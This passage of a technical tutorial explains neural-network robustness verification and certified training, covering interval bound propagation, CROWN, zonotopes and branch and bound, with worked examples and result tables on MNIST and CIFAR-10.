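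1. Find limits $l$ and $u$ for the input of every hidden ReLU.
2. Merge the last layer, so that the margin is $c'^\top h + d'$.
3. Replace each $h_j$ with a line in its own input $z_j$. Use the upper line if its coefficient is positive and the lower line if it is negative, so that the expression can only rise. A ReLU that is always on becomes $z_j$, and one that is always off becomes 0.
4. Substitute $z = Wh + b$ from the layer before, and collect the coefficients.
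5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until only the input is left. The margin is then at most $a^\top x + s$ for some vector $a$ and number $s$.
6. Maximise this over the input box, which gives $a^\top x_0 + \epsilon\|a\|_1 + s$ if the box is not clipped.

The calculation takes absolute values only in step 6. By then, paths with opposite signs have already cancelled in step 4.

On the worked network at $\epsilon = 0.1$, both ReLUs are on, so step 3 changes nothing. Substituting back gives

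$$-2(x_1 + x_2) + 2(x_1 - x_2) + 0.1 = -4x_2 + 0.1,$$

which is at most −0.3. That is the true worst-case margin for class C. Intervals had already ruled out B, so the input now has a certificate.

The one-input network from the first section has two unstable ReLUs. Its margin was $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x) + 4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 0.5) - 1.5$ for $x$ between −1 and 1, with a true maximum of 0.5 and an interval bound of 1.5. The chords are $(1 - x)/2$ for the first ReLU and $(x + 1)/4$ for the second, so the margin is at most

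$$\frac{1 - x}{2} + (x + 1) - 1.5 = 0.5x.$$

This reaches 0.5 at $x = 1$, so the bound is exact. The two chords can't peak together because one falls as the other rises. With a true logit of 2.5, where the interval bound failed, the linear bound is −0.5, which proves that no attack exists.

### Zonotopes

A zonotope records the same links in a different form. It writes each value as a centre plus multiples of shared noise terms, each between −1 and 1. In the worked network, $x_1 = 0.6 + 0.1e_1$ and $x_2 = 0.2 + 0.1e_2$, so

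$$h_1 = 0.8 + 0.1e_1 + 0.1e_2, \qquad h_2 = 0.4 + 0.1e_1 - 0.1e_2.$$

These two expressions describe the diamond of reachable hidden vectors exactly, whereas intervals can only give a box around it. In the margin for C, $e_1$ cancels, which leaves $-0.7 - 0.4e_2$, and the maximum is again −0.3.

At an unstable ReLU, a zonotope's upper and lower lines must have the same slope, and a new noise term covers the gap between them. For an input $z$ in [−1, 1], the output is bounded to within $1/4$ of $z/2 + 1/4$. This allows −0.5 at $z = -1$, although a ReLU's output is never negative. CROWN and DeepPoly let the two slopes differ, and Salman and colleagues report that this gives better results than DeepZ, a zonotope-based verifier.

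### Where the hidden limits come from

Step 1 takes most of CROWN's running time. To find the limits for each hidden unit, CROWN treats that unit as the output and runs the whole backward calculation. For a network of $L$ layers with $n$ units each, Zhang and colleagues estimate that CROWN takes about $Ln$ times as long as an ordinary pass. With five layers of 1,000 units, that is about 5,000 times as long.

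The hybrid method CROWN-IBP uses intervals for step 1 and then runs a single backward pass for the margins. That pass carries one row of coefficients per class, so for ten classes it takes about ten times as long as an ordinary pass, however wide the hidden layers are. The saving is also large for convolutions, because a program that starts from a few rows can go backwards with the transposed convolution that graphics processors already support, without writing out a full matrix.

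For a network with one hidden layer, CROWN-IBP gives the same bound as CROWN, because interval limits are exact after the first affine layer. In deeper networks, the interval limits are wider, which raises the chords. At $z = 0$, the chord is 0.5 above the ReLU for limits of [−1, 1] and 5 above it for [−10, 10]. Wider limits also make more ReLUs count as unstable.

Lyu, Guo and colleagues (2021) suggest another compromise in *Towards Evaluating and Training Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*. Their linear bound propagation (LBP) carries linear functions of the input forwards, so each layer needs only one step back instead of a full trip to the input. They timed five combinations on an ordinary MNIST classifier with one graphics processor:

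| Method | Limits for hidden layers | Bound at the output | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | Intervals | Intervals | 0.006 |
| CROWN-IBP | Intervals | Backward pass | 0.011 |
| LBP | Forward linear | Forward linear | 0.027 |
| CROWN-LBP | Forward linear | Backward pass | 0.032 |
| CROWN | Backward passes | Backward pass | 0.25 |

At these speeds, interval bounds would take a minute for the 10,000 MNIST test images, and CROWN would take about 42 minutes. The difference grows with the size of the network. On a large convolutional network for CIFAR-10, CROWN did not fit into the GPU's 12 GB of memory, and took about half an hour per image on a CPU.

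Memory is often the bigger constraint. CROWN stores a matrix of coefficients between pairs of layers, whereas an interval pass stores two numbers per unit. For two layers of 30,000 units, one CROWN matrix takes 3.6 GB in single precision. Lyu and colleagues found that even a small four-layer convolutional network needed more than 12 GB for one CIFAR-10 image.

The bounds rank similarly by training time. One of the MNIST networks that Zhang and colleagues tested took 17 minutes to train with intervals and 61 minutes with CROWN-IBP. With Wong and Kolter's bound, which is closely related to CROWN, it took almost 45 hours, even with random projections to speed it up. Across their networks, CROWN-IBP training took 1.5 to 3.5 times as long as interval training. These ratios understate how much slower the CROWN-IBP bound is to compute, because they used it only while the radius was increasing.

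### Do linear bounds always beat intervals?

Zhang and colleagues found that linear bounds can be looser than interval bounds on networks trained with interval bounds, even though a linear bound keeps more information than a box. For a small MNIST network at $\epsilon = 0.3$, the certified error was 10.68% with intervals, 65.26% with CROWN and 97.77% with Wong and Kolter's bound. For CIFAR-10 at $\epsilon = 8/255$, the figures were 73.34%, 82.68% and 91.44%.

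Lyu and colleagues traced this to the choice of the lower line. By default, CROWN sets $\alpha = 1$ if $u > |l|$ and $\alpha = 0$ otherwise, which minimises the area between the two lines. But the smallest area doesn't always give the best bound. Take two simple margins, with $x$ between −1 and 2. (A network with a residual connection can compute the second one.)

| Margin | Intervals | Lines with $\alpha = 0$ | Lines with $\alpha = 1$ | True maximum |
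|---|---|---|---|---|
| $-\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| $x - \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The default rule chooses $\alpha = 1$ in both cases, because 2 is greater than 1. The resulting bound is exact for the second margin but worse than the interval bound for the first, because the line $h \ge z$ allows the ReLU to output −1 at $x = -1$, which the box rules out.

In a deep network, later layers can amplify such impossible values. On a CIFAR-10 network trained with intervals, intervals gave an average margin bound of −2.1 and a certified error of 70.10%. CROWN-IBP gave 12.0 and 85.66%, and LBP gave about 246,000 and 100%.

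With $\alpha = 0$ at every unstable ReLU, linear bounds are never looser than intervals. Lyu and colleagues prove this by showing that interval propagation is a special case of CROWN in which both lines are flat, at the ReLU's lowest and highest outputs. Since tighter lines always lead to tighter final bounds, they only need to compare the lines at each ReLU. For an unstable ReLU, the flat lower line is at zero, the same as with $\alpha = 0$, and the chord is never above the flat upper line. If a ReLU is always on, its exact line lies between the two flat ones.

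With this choice, CROWN-IBP gave a certified error of 70.01% on the same CIFAR-10 network, compared with 70.10% for intervals. The gain was small because most ReLUs in that network are always off, and both methods treat those exactly. On an ordinary MNIST classifier, where more than 95% of the ReLUs were unstable, CROWN's default rule usually gave tighter bounds than $\alpha = 0$.

So neither rule is best for all networks. Since every valid choice of slopes gives a sound bound, a verifier can compute several bounds and keep the lowest. It can also adjust the slopes for each input by gradient descent, as the later verifier $\alpha$-CROWN does. For the margin $0.5x - \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ on the same interval, $\alpha = 0$ gives a bound of 1 and $\alpha = 1$ gives 0.5, but $\alpha = 0.5$ gives the true maximum of 0.

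### The limit for methods that treat each neuron alone

A linear program can keep all three sides of every triangle, instead of choosing one lower line, and find the best bound they jointly imply. Salman and colleagues show that this bound is the tightest possible for a large family of methods that relax each ReLU separately, including CROWN, DeepPoly, zonotopes, and Wong and Kolter's bound. Working with the dual problem, as Wong and Kolter do, does not give a tighter bound.

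The hidden layer of the worked network shows what even the triangles lose. Move the starting point to the origin and set $\epsilon = 1$, so that both ReLU inputs, $x_1 + x_2$ and $x_1 - x_2$, range over [−2, 2]. Let the margin be $h_1 + h_2 - 2.5$. Its true maximum is −0.5, because $h_1 + h_2$ never exceeds 2. Intervals allow both units to reach 2, so they give 1.5. The chords give $h_1 \le (x_1 + x_2)/2 + 1$ and $h_2 \le (x_1 - x_2)/2 + 1$, so the margin is at most

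$$x_1 + 2 - 2.5 = x_1 - 0.5,$$

which reaches 0.5 at $x_1 = 1$. The linear program can't do better. At $x = (1, 0)$, each triangle allows an output of 1.5, although both ReLUs actually output 1. Each output is plausible if we look at one ReLU at a time, and only a constraint on both together would exclude the pair.

To see how much this matters in practice, Salman and colleagues solved the full linear programs on a cluster of 1,000 processors, using more than 22 processor-years. The table shows results for three MNIST networks, each with two hidden layers of only 100 units. The exact solver is the mixed-integer method of Tjeng and colleagues with a one-hour time limit. Its result is a range when it leaves some images undecided.

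| Training | $\epsilon$ | PGD error | Exact solver | Best linear program | Wong and Kolter's bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 20.37% | 20.43–48.67% | 65.70% | 75.85% |
| PGD | 0.1 | 15.86% | 16.25–34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| Wong and Kolter's bound | 0.1 | 13.39% | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |

For the network trained with PGD, the best linear program leaves 61.59% of the test images uncertified, while the exact solver leaves at most 34.37%. So at least 27% of the images are safe, but no method in the family can certify them. The full linear programs improved on Wong and Kolter's bound, which takes much less compute, by about ten percentage points, far too little to close the gap. The gap is small only for the network trained on a bound of this kind.

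They also found that, for MNIST networks with ordinary or PGD training, the smallest radius at which PGD found an attack was 1.5 to 5 times the largest certified radius. This comparison used only ten images per dataset, and part of the gap may come from attacks that PGD missed.

### Relaxing several neurons together

Semidefinite programs go beyond this limit by adding variables for the products of pairs of values, so they can express constraints that involve several neurons. For a layer of $n$ neurons, the products form an $n \times n$ matrix, and the computation grows roughly as $n^3$. *SDP-CROWN* (Chiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that this makes them impractical for networks with more than about 10,000 neurons, even with the best current solvers.

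One method adds an idea from semidefinite programs to linear propagation, with one extra parameter per layer. It is designed for Euclidean perturbations, where the usual linear bounds do badly because verifiers choose each ReLU's bounding lines using a box around the Euclidean ball.

On a CIFAR-10 network with 65,000 neurons, $\alpha$-CROWN certified 2.5% of the images, and $\beta$-CROWN, which adds branch and bound, certified 5.0%. Multiplying together limits on how much each layer can stretch distances certified 47.5% in negligible time, so a crude bound again certified more images than more elaborate ones. SDP-CROWN certified 63.5%, at 73 seconds per image. These figures don't carry over to the $\ell_\infty$ ball, where the usual linear bounds are close to the best possible for each neuron.

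### Mixed-integer programs and branch and bound

Mixed-integer programs represent the state of each unstable ReLU with a 0/1 variable $\delta$. A standard encoding is

$$h \ge 0, \qquad h \ge z, \qquad h \le u\delta, \qquad h \le z - l(1 - \delta).$$

The constraints force $h = z$ when $\delta = 1$ and $h = 0$ when $\delta = 0$. If $\delta$ can take any value between 0 and 1, the allowed pairs $(z, h)$ form the triangle again. The solver starts from this relaxation and fixes the $\delta$ variables one at a time. The limits $l$ and $u$ appear in the encoding, so tighter limits make the program easier to solve.

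Branch and bound is the general form of this search. It computes a bound, and if the bound is not good enough, it splits the problem into cases and bounds each one separately. In the example above, the triangles gave a margin bound of 0.5. Suppose we split on $h_1$. If $h_1$ is off, the margin is at most $0 + 2 - 2.5 = -0.5$, so this case is done. If $h_1$ is on, the bound is still 0.5, so we split on $h_2$. Both resulting cases are linear and have a maximum of −0.5, which completes the proof with three final cases instead of the four on/off patterns.

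The number of cases can still grow exponentially, so the speed of computing each bound matters as much as its tightness. Many current verifiers therefore bound each case with linear propagation on graphics processors instead of calling an outside solver.

### Intervals inside current verifiers

Each split in this kind of search shrinks the set of possible inputs, so the bounds on the hidden units could be tighter, but recomputing them with CROWN for every case would take too long. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) explains that existing verifiers usually compute these bounds once at the start and then leave them fixed.

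Their remedy is to shrink the input box around the remaining inputs and reuse bounds from the first pass. That pass already produces linear functions of the input that bound each hidden unit, and these stay valid for any smaller set of inputs. The verifier evaluates them over the smaller box with the affine rule of interval propagation, $a^\top \mu + |a|^\top r$ plus a constant, applied directly to the input box instead of layer by layer.

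In the example with the margin $h_1 + h_2 - 2.5$, this removes the need to split at all. The first bound was $x_1 - 0.5$, so only inputs with $x_1 \ge 0.5$ could still be attacks. On the smaller box, both ReLU inputs range over [−0.5, 2] instead of [−2, 2]. The new chords are $0.8z + 0.4$, and the margin is at most

$$0.8(x_1 + x_2) + 0.8(x_1 - x_2) + 0.8 - 2.5 = 1.6x_1 - 1.7 \le -0.1.$$

For a network with hidden layers of 4,096, 2,048 and 100 units, Zhou and colleagues report that repeating the full propagation can take 10 seconds per case, while re-evaluating the stored functions takes 0.3 seconds. A more precise variant, which uses the linear constraints directly instead of a smaller box, took 0.0028 seconds per round. A commercial linear programming solver limited to ten iterations took 2.47 seconds to produce bounds of similar accuracy. On some benchmarks, their methods reduced the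 number of cases by up to 96%.

Clip-and-Verify is part of $\alpha,\beta$-CROWN, which its developers say won the 2025 edition of VNN-COMP, a competition that runs neural network verifiers on common benchmarks. Chiu and colleagues write that many highly ranked entries in the competition rely on bound propagation. Such a verifier uses linear functions to track dependencies through the network and interval arithmetic to turn those functions into numerical bounds.

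## How can training make a loose bound nearly exact?

The looseness of an interval bound depends on the weights, which training sets. If training lowers the margin bounds, and not only the loss on the original images, it also removes most of the looseness.

### A loss that limits the worst case

Cross-entropy depends on the logits only through the attack margins. For an input $x$ with true class $y$,

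$$\ell(x) = \ln\Big(1 + \sum_{t \ne y} e^{m_t(x)}\Big).$$

This loss rises with every margin, and no allowed perturbation can raise a margin above its bound. Replacing each margin with its bound therefore gives an upper limit on the worst-case loss:

$$\max_{x \in B} \ell(x) \;\le\; \ln\Big(1 + \sum_{t \ne y} e^{\overline{m}_t}\Big).$$

The code in *From adversarial examples to training robust models* computes the right-hand side by passing the vector of margin bounds, with a zero for the true class, to the standard cross-entropy function.

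For the worked network at $\epsilon = 0.1$, the ordinary loss at $x_0$ is 0.67, the worst-case loss is 0.78, and the interval bounds of −0.4 and 0.1 give an upper limit of 1.02 on the worst-case loss. The intervals cause only part of the gap between 0.78 and 1.02. The exact worst-case margins, −0.4 and −0.3, would still give a limit of 0.88, because the formula combines the two peaks even though they occur at different inputs, $x_2 = 0.3$ for B and $x_2 = 0.1$ for C.

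The average of the new loss, divided by $\ln 2$, is also an upper bound on the certified error. An input without a certificate has at least one margin bound of zero or more, so its loss is at least $\ln 2$, or about 0.69.

An interval pass consists of matrix products, absolute values and ReLUs, which are differentiable except at isolated kinks, so ordinary backpropagation can compute the gradient of the bound. Training can therefore minimise an upper limit on the worst-case loss, which ensures that the worst-case loss is low whenever the limit is low. Adversarial training minimises the loss at the perturbations that PGD finds, which is only a lower limit, so the worst-case loss can remain high even when this loss is low.

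The gradient shows how training tightens the bound. In the form with centres and half-widths, the margin bound is $c'^\top \mu + |c'|^\top r + d'$, and its derivative with respect to $c'_j$ is

$$\mu_j + \mathrm{sign}(c'_j)\, r_j.$$

The second term pushes each weight towards zero, and pushes harder on the weights of units with wide intervals. In the section on looseness, two identical units added $50h_3 - 50h_4$ to the logit of C. With general weights $a$ and $-a$, they add $0.2a$ to the bound for C at $\epsilon = 0.1$, but nothing to the logit itself. Interval training therefore reduces $a$ at every step. Ordinary and adversarial training don't push $a$ down, because the network's output is the same for every value of $a$.

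### Why training at the full radius collapses

According to the tutorial, a network that starts training at the full radius of 0.1 ends up assigning all ten digits equal probability and never recovers. Gowal and colleagues report a similar failure at $\epsilon = 0.4$, where no network trained without a gradual increase in the radius exceeded 11.35% accuracy. A classifier that always predicts "one" has the same accuracy, since 1,135 of the 10,000 MNIST test images show that digit.

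Because the intervals are wide at initialisation, collapse greatly reduces the loss. The tutorial's network starts with half-widths of around 100 in its last hidden layer, so its margin bounds, and therefore the loss, are probably in the hundreds. A network that ignores its input has a loss of only $\ln 10$, or about 2.3.

A simplified case explains why the network then stays there. Take two equally common classes, A and B, and a single hidden unit $h$. Its interval has centre $\mu_A$ for images of A and $\mu_B$ for images of B, with half-width $r$ in both cases. The last layer computes the margin of B over A as $wh + d$. The margin bounds are

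$$w\mu_A + |w|r + d \quad \text{for images of A}, \qquad -w\mu_B + |w|r - d \quad \text{for images of B}.$$

A collapsed network has $w = d = 0$. Moving $w$ slightly away from zero changes the average loss by about

$$\tfrac14 \big[\, w(\mu_A - \mu_B) + 2|w|r \,\big].$$

This can be negative only if $|\mu_A - \mu_B| > 2r$, meaning the intervals of the two classes do not overlap. If they overlap, ignoring the unit is the best choice, and since the loss is convex in $w$ and $d$, no larger change to them lowers it. The same holds for many units if the intervals overlap at each of them. Gradient descent does not change the hidden layers either, because their gradient passes through $w$ and is therefore zero.

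Interval half-widths shrink with the radius $\epsilon$, so when $\epsilon$ is small enough, the intervals of different classes separate and the last layer can learn. Training therefore usually starts with a small $\epsilon$ and raises it slowly, so that the weights can adapt before the intervals become wide.

### The mixed loss and the schedule

Gowal and colleagues combine this schedule with a loss that keeps some weight on the unperturbed image:

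$$L = \kappa\,\ell(x_0) + (1 - \kappa)\ln\Big(1 + \sum_{t \ne y} e^{\overline{m}_t(\epsilon)}\Big).$$

Training starts with $\kappa = 1$ and $\epsilon = 0$. On MNIST, both stay fixed for the first 2,000 steps. Over the next 10,000 steps, $\epsilon$ rises linearly to the training radius and $\kappa$ falls linearly to its final value. Training then runs for another 48,000 steps. The final value of $\kappa$ is 0 or ½, whichever gave the better result.

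In the two-class example, the mixed loss replaces $2|w|r$ with $2(1-\kappa)|w|r$. With $\kappa = ½$, the last layer can therefore start to learn from intervals twice as wide as before. Gowal and colleagues justify the ordinary term differently, saying that it gives a better balance between ordinary and certified accuracy.

The training radius can also be larger than the radius at which the network has to be safe. For CIFAR-10, they trained with a radius 10% larger. On MNIST, their best network at $\epsilon = 0.3$ was trained at 0.4.

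### One training run

The tutorial trains its network for 25 passes over the MNIST training images (epochs), on a schedule it describes as picked rather randomly. It uses only the interval loss. The table shows the test errors after selected epochs. The certified error is always for $\epsilon = 0.1$, regardless of the training radius at that epoch.

| Epoch | Training radius | Clean error | Certified error at 0.1 |
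|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.01 | 2.29% | 100% |
| 6 | 0.05 | 16.22% | 82.85% |
| 10 | 0.05 | 5.71% | 16.92% |
| 11 | 0.1 | 6.84% | 12.99% |
| 25 | 0.1 | 5.15% | 9.67% |

Up to a training radius of 0.01, the network learns to classify but gains no certificates at 0.1. When the training radius jumps to 0.05, clean accuracy drops by almost 14 percentage points, but the network recovers most of this within four epochs. By the end, the certified error is less than two percentage points above the PGD error of 7.79%. The clean error is still well above the 0.85% of the tutorial's PGD-trained network, which got no interval certificates at 0.1.

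A more careful schedule gives much better results. At the same radius, Gowal and colleagues' best network had a clean error of 1.06% and an interval-certified error of 2.92%.

### What Gowal and colleagues achieved in 2018

Most work on certified training before Gowal and colleagues' paper looked for tighter bounds. They used a looser one and put the time saved into bigger networks and more tuning. They trained three convolutional networks, with about 8,000, 47,000 and 230,000 hidden units on CIFAR-10. For the smallest network on MNIST, an epoch took 1.5 seconds with ordinary training, 3.5 seconds with intervals, and 8.5 seconds with adversarial training using seven PGD steps. It took two minutes with the method of Wong and colleagues, which uses a tighter linear bound. Gowal and colleagues couldn't train the largest network with that method.

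The trained networks were also checked with the mixed-integer method of Tjeng and colleagues to measure how loose the interval bounds were. SVHN, the third dataset in the table, consists of photographs of house numbers.

| Dataset | $\epsilon$ | Clean error | PGD error | Certified error, intervals | Certified error, exact solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 1.06% | 2.11% | 2.92% | 2.23% |
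| MNIST | 0.2 | 1.66% | 3.90% | 4.53% | 4.48% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 1.66% | 6.12% | 8.21% | 8.05% |
| MNIST | 0.4 | 1.66% | 10.34% | 15.01% | 14.88% |
| SVHN | 0.01 | 14.82% | 32.46% | 39.35% | 37.60% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 29.84% | 45.09% | 55.88% | 49.98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 50.51% | 65.23% | 68.44% | 67.96% |

On MNIST at 0.3, the solver certified only 0.16% of the test images that interval bounds had not. On CIFAR-10, it added 0.48% at 8/255 and 5.9% at 2/255, so at 2/255 interval bounds failed to certify about one in eight of the images that the solver could. In general, the two methods agree most closely where the training radius was large.

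The last column is not always exact. The solver had ten minutes per image, followed by an attempt with a linear program, and any image still undecided counted as attackable, so the true gap between intervals and an exact answer may be larger than the table shows. A small gap also shows only that the two methods certify nearly the same images; the margin bounds could still be far from the true margins.

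Gowal and colleagues improved on the best earlier certified errors they cite, from 19.32% to 8.05% on MNIST at a radius of 0.3, and from 78.22% to 67.96% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Their results table also lists an earlier 73.33% for CIFAR-10 at the slightly smaller radius of 0.03. Earlier methods did better in two cases. Wong and colleagues had reached 46.11% on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, and Dvijotham and colleagues had reached 37.56% on SVHN, just below the new 37.60%. Gowal and colleagues also trained a network on ImageNet, reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, with a certified error of 93.87% at 1/255. This is better than the 99.9% error expected from guessing among the 1,000 classes, but the network's clean error was 84.04%.

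### Did later authors reproduce the CIFAR-10 result?

Later work matched the certified error at 8/255 with a different training recipe. Shi and colleagues trained a similar seven-layer network on plain interval bounds for 160 epochs instead of 3,200. Its certified error averaged 69.43% over five runs, or 67.01% with batch normalisation after every layer, compared with the original 68.44%. The clean errors were 57.08% and 53.80%, both higher than the original 50.51%.

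In a footnote, Zhang and colleagues say that the original result also involved training on PGD attacks, which may explain this difference. If they are right, the result is not a pure example of interval training. The length of training matters too. When Gowal and colleagues themselves trained for 350 epochs with smaller batches, they reached only 71.70%.

*Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* reports a clean error of 52.65% and a certified error of 65.83% for an interval-trained network at 8/255, and 32.07% and 44.15% at 2/255. Both clean errors are again higher than those of Gowal and colleagues. Both certified errors are lower, though part of that improvement may come from using a newer, more precise verifier.

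### Shorter schedules

Training for 3,200 epochs removes much of the speed advantage of intervals. Shi and colleagues trace the need for such long schedules to wide intervals at initialisation and a tendency of interval training to switch units off. Switching a ReLU off for every allowed input is an easy way to tighten the bounds, because its output interval then has zero width. But the unit also stops passing on information and gradient, and too many such units leave the network with little capacity.

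Their first change is to the initial weights. With normally distributed weights of standard deviation $\sigma$, an affine layer and its ReLU multiply the average interval width by

$$\frac{n}{2}\,\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}},$$

where $n$ is the number of inputs per unit. Setting this factor to 1 gives $\sigma = \sqrt{2\pi}/n$. For a unit with 576 inputs, the weights are then 13.5 times smaller than under Kaiming initialisation.

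The second change is to add batch normalisation after every affine layer, including the fully connected ones, where earlier work left it out. This shifts the interval centres towards zero, so some units stay on and others stay off.

The third change adds two penalties while the radius is rising. Let $\Delta_0$ be the average width of the input intervals, $\Delta_i$ the average width before the ReLUs of hidden layer $i$, $m$ the number of hidden layers, and $\rho$ a tolerance between 0 and 1. The first penalty is

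$$\frac{1}{\rho m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\rho - \frac{\Delta_0}{\Delta_i}\Big).$$

The first penalty is zero as long as no layer's intervals are more than $1/\rho$ times as wide as the input intervals. The second penalty compares how much the always-on units and the always-off units contribute to the mean and the variance of the layer's interval centres. It applies when one group's contribution is less than $\rho$ times the other's. The weight on both penalties falls to zero as $\epsilon$ reaches its target, so the final phase of training uses the interval loss alone.

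The table shows what each change contributed on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with 160 epochs and averages over five runs.

| Batch normalisation | New initial weights | Penalties | Clean error | Certified error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | No | 57.08% | 69.43% |
| Convolutions only | No | No | 57.21% | 69.21% |
| Every layer | No | No | 53.80% | 67.01% |
| Every layer | Yes | No | 54.59% | 67.63% |
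| Every layer | No | Both | 52.45% | 66.34% |
| Every layer | Yes | Both | 51.72% | 65.58% |

Batch normalisation in every layer accounts for more than half of the total improvement. The new initial weights do not help by themselves. The two-class example suggests that this is because scaling down the weights shrinks the distance between the classes' centres as well as the intervals, so intervals that overlapped before still overlap. The new weights do help when combined with the penalties, by 0.76 percentage points. Shi and colleagues suggest that these weights make the width penalty easier to minimise.

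A whole run of the new schedule takes about 2.6 hours on one graphics card. The original 3,200 epochs take an estimated 45 hours of graphics card time, so the new schedule takes roughly one-seventeenth of the time and has a lower certified error.

### Why tighter bounds often train worse

Training with a tighter bound usually doesn't work better than training with this loose one. In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) trained the same small convolutional network on MNIST with each of five bounds, then certified each resulting network at $\epsilon = 0.3$ with the bound used to train it. They ranked the bounds by tightness by applying each one to an ordinarily trained network at many radii and measuring the area under the curve of certified accuracy, which is larger for a tighter bound.

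| Bound used in training | Area on an ordinary network | Certified accuracy after training | Continuous | Low sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0.73 | 86.8% | Yes | Yes |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7% | No | Yes |
| CROWN-IBP | 2.15 | 75.4% | No | No |
| Zonotopes (DeepZ) | 3.00 | 69.8% | Yes | No |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% | No | No |

The hBox method carries linear functions exactly through affine layers and stable ReLUs, but uses an interval at each unstable ReLU. It is provably tighter than intervals on every network. With the weights that are best for intervals, hBox would therefore certify at least as many images as intervals do, so its best possible result cannot be worse. Its actual result is worse, so the training must have failed to find good weights. Jovanović and colleagues attribute this failure to two properties of the loss, listed in the last two columns of the table.

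First, interval bounds change continuously with the network's weights, because affine layers and ReLUs are continuous. CROWN's bounds can jump. For example, take the margin $-\mathrm{ReLU}(x + w)$, where $x$ lies between −1 and 1 and training can change $w$. The true maximum is 0 for every $w$ between −1 and 1, and intervals give exactly that. CROWN's default rule uses the flat lower line when $w \le 0$, which also gives 0. When $w$ rises above zero, the rule switches to the sloping line and the bound becomes $1 - w$, so it jumps from 0 to 1. Gradient descent on the bound then raises $w$ further, although lowering it slightly would bring the bound back to 0. Zonotope bounds are also continuous, because their lines change smoothly into the exact ones when a ReLU becomes stable.

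The second property is sensitivity, or how complicated the bound is as a function of the weights. Suppose we move the first layer's weights a distance $\delta$ along the gradient. Interval bounds change piecewise linearly with $\delta$. In a linear relaxation, each chord has slope $u/(u - l)$, where $u$ and $l$ both depend on $\delta$. Later layers multiply and add these fractions, so the bound becomes a ratio of polynomials whose degree can grow exponentially with depth. For CROWN and zonotopes with two hidden layers of 100 units, the formula of Jovanović and colleagues gives an upper limit of 60,000 on the degree, though the actual degree may be lower. Such functions can have many local minima where gradient descent gets stuck.

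When the comparison was repeated with fully connected and convolutional networks on three other image datasets, intervals came first in five of the six combinations. The exception was a fully connected network on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, where CROWN-IBP certified 41.1% and intervals certified 40.4%.

The bounds in these comparisons differ in many ways at once, so a separate experiment by Jovanović and colleagues comes closer to isolating the effect of continuity. They loosened the interval bounds by adding a constant $\omega$ on both sides before every ReLU, then made a second version that adds a varying amount of at most $\omega$, which is tighter but introduces jumps. With $\omega = 2$, the constant version certified 73.4% of the MNIST images. The second version certified 78.3% with the fewest jumps, 24.9% with many and 11.3% with the most. At $\omega = 0.01$, the number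 of jumps made almost no difference. So tightness still helps in training, but enough large jumps can outweigh that benefit.

### How training changes the weights

*Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* approaches the question from the other side and asks what interval training does to the network. Its main tool is the tightness measure from the section on looseness, the true half-width divided by the interval half-width. For a network of linear layers and an input box of equal half-widths, it is

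$$\text{tightness} = \frac{|W_L \cdots W_2 W_1|\,\mathbf{1}}{|W_L| \cdots |W_2|\,|W_1|\,\mathbf{1}},$$

with one value for each output. For a ReLU network, the local version removes the units that are off at the given input and applies the same formula. In the worked network with a merged last layer, the tightness is 1 for the margin of B and 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 for the margin of C.

A theorem in the paper gives conditions under which interval training raises tightness, the ratio $T/S$ of a true half-width $T$ to the corresponding interval half-width $S$. The interval loss pushes $S$ down, which raises $T/S$ if $S$ falls by a larger percentage than $T$ does. To ensure this, the theorem assumes that $T$, relative to its size, responds at most half as strongly to the weights as $S$ does. It also assumes a linear network with the same tightness for every input-output pair. Under these assumptions,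 the part of the gradient that interval training adds to ordinary training never points towards lower tightness.

The experiments are stronger evidence than the theorem, because the theorem's first assumption already contains much of the conclusion and its result covers only single gradient steps, not the end of training. On CIFAR-10, a four-layer network trained with intervals had a tightness of 0.803 at $\epsilon = 2/255$ and 0.977 at $8/255$. When the network was trained with PGD instead, its tightness was below 0.01 at both radii. The higher tightness of interval training at the larger radius fits the results of Gowal and colleagues, whose intervals came much closer to the exact solver at $8/255$ than at $2/255$.

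High tightness restricts which functions the network can compute, because opposing paths must largely disappear. In an experiment with a three-layer network, interval training gave lower certified accuracy than competing methods at radii up to 0.005 and higher certified accuracy at radii of 0.01 and above. At small radii, the restriction lowers certified accuracy more than the tighter bounds raise it. Gowal and colleagues saw another sign of the restriction in the first layer of their interval-trained networks, where most filter weights were close to zero. They recommend larger networks to make up for the lost capacity.

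The extra capacity should come from width rather than depth. Among networks of 3 to 13 layers trained with intervals at 2/255, those with 7 layers had the highest certified accuracy on the training images. In deeper networks, tightness rose again and accuracy fell, which suggests the restriction had become too strong. Widening a 7-layer network kept improving certified accuracy on the training images, with diminishing returns. The gains on test images were small, and *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* overstates them when it reports an improvement in every setting. For plain interval training on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, doubling the width lowered certified accuracy from 34.17% to 33.98%.

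### How the two explanations fit together

Both explanations imply that a bound's tightness on an ordinary network poorly predicts how useful it is for training, since training changes the network. Jovanović and colleagues explain why gradient descent can optimize the interval loss, and the tightness measure describes the network that results.

Besides continuity and low sensitivity, a useful training bound must have a kind of looseness that the weights can remove, as they can with opposing paths. The interval bound with a constant $\omega$ added is continuous and has low sensitivity, yet at $\omega = 5$ it certified only 13.4% of the MNIST images. Nor can the other bounds be ranked correctly by these two properties alone. CROWN-IBP lacks both and hBox lacks only one, but on the fully connected MNIST network CROWN-IBP certified 70.5% and hBox 57.0%. Jovanović and colleagues accept that the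 effect of each property depends on the setting and is hard to quantify.

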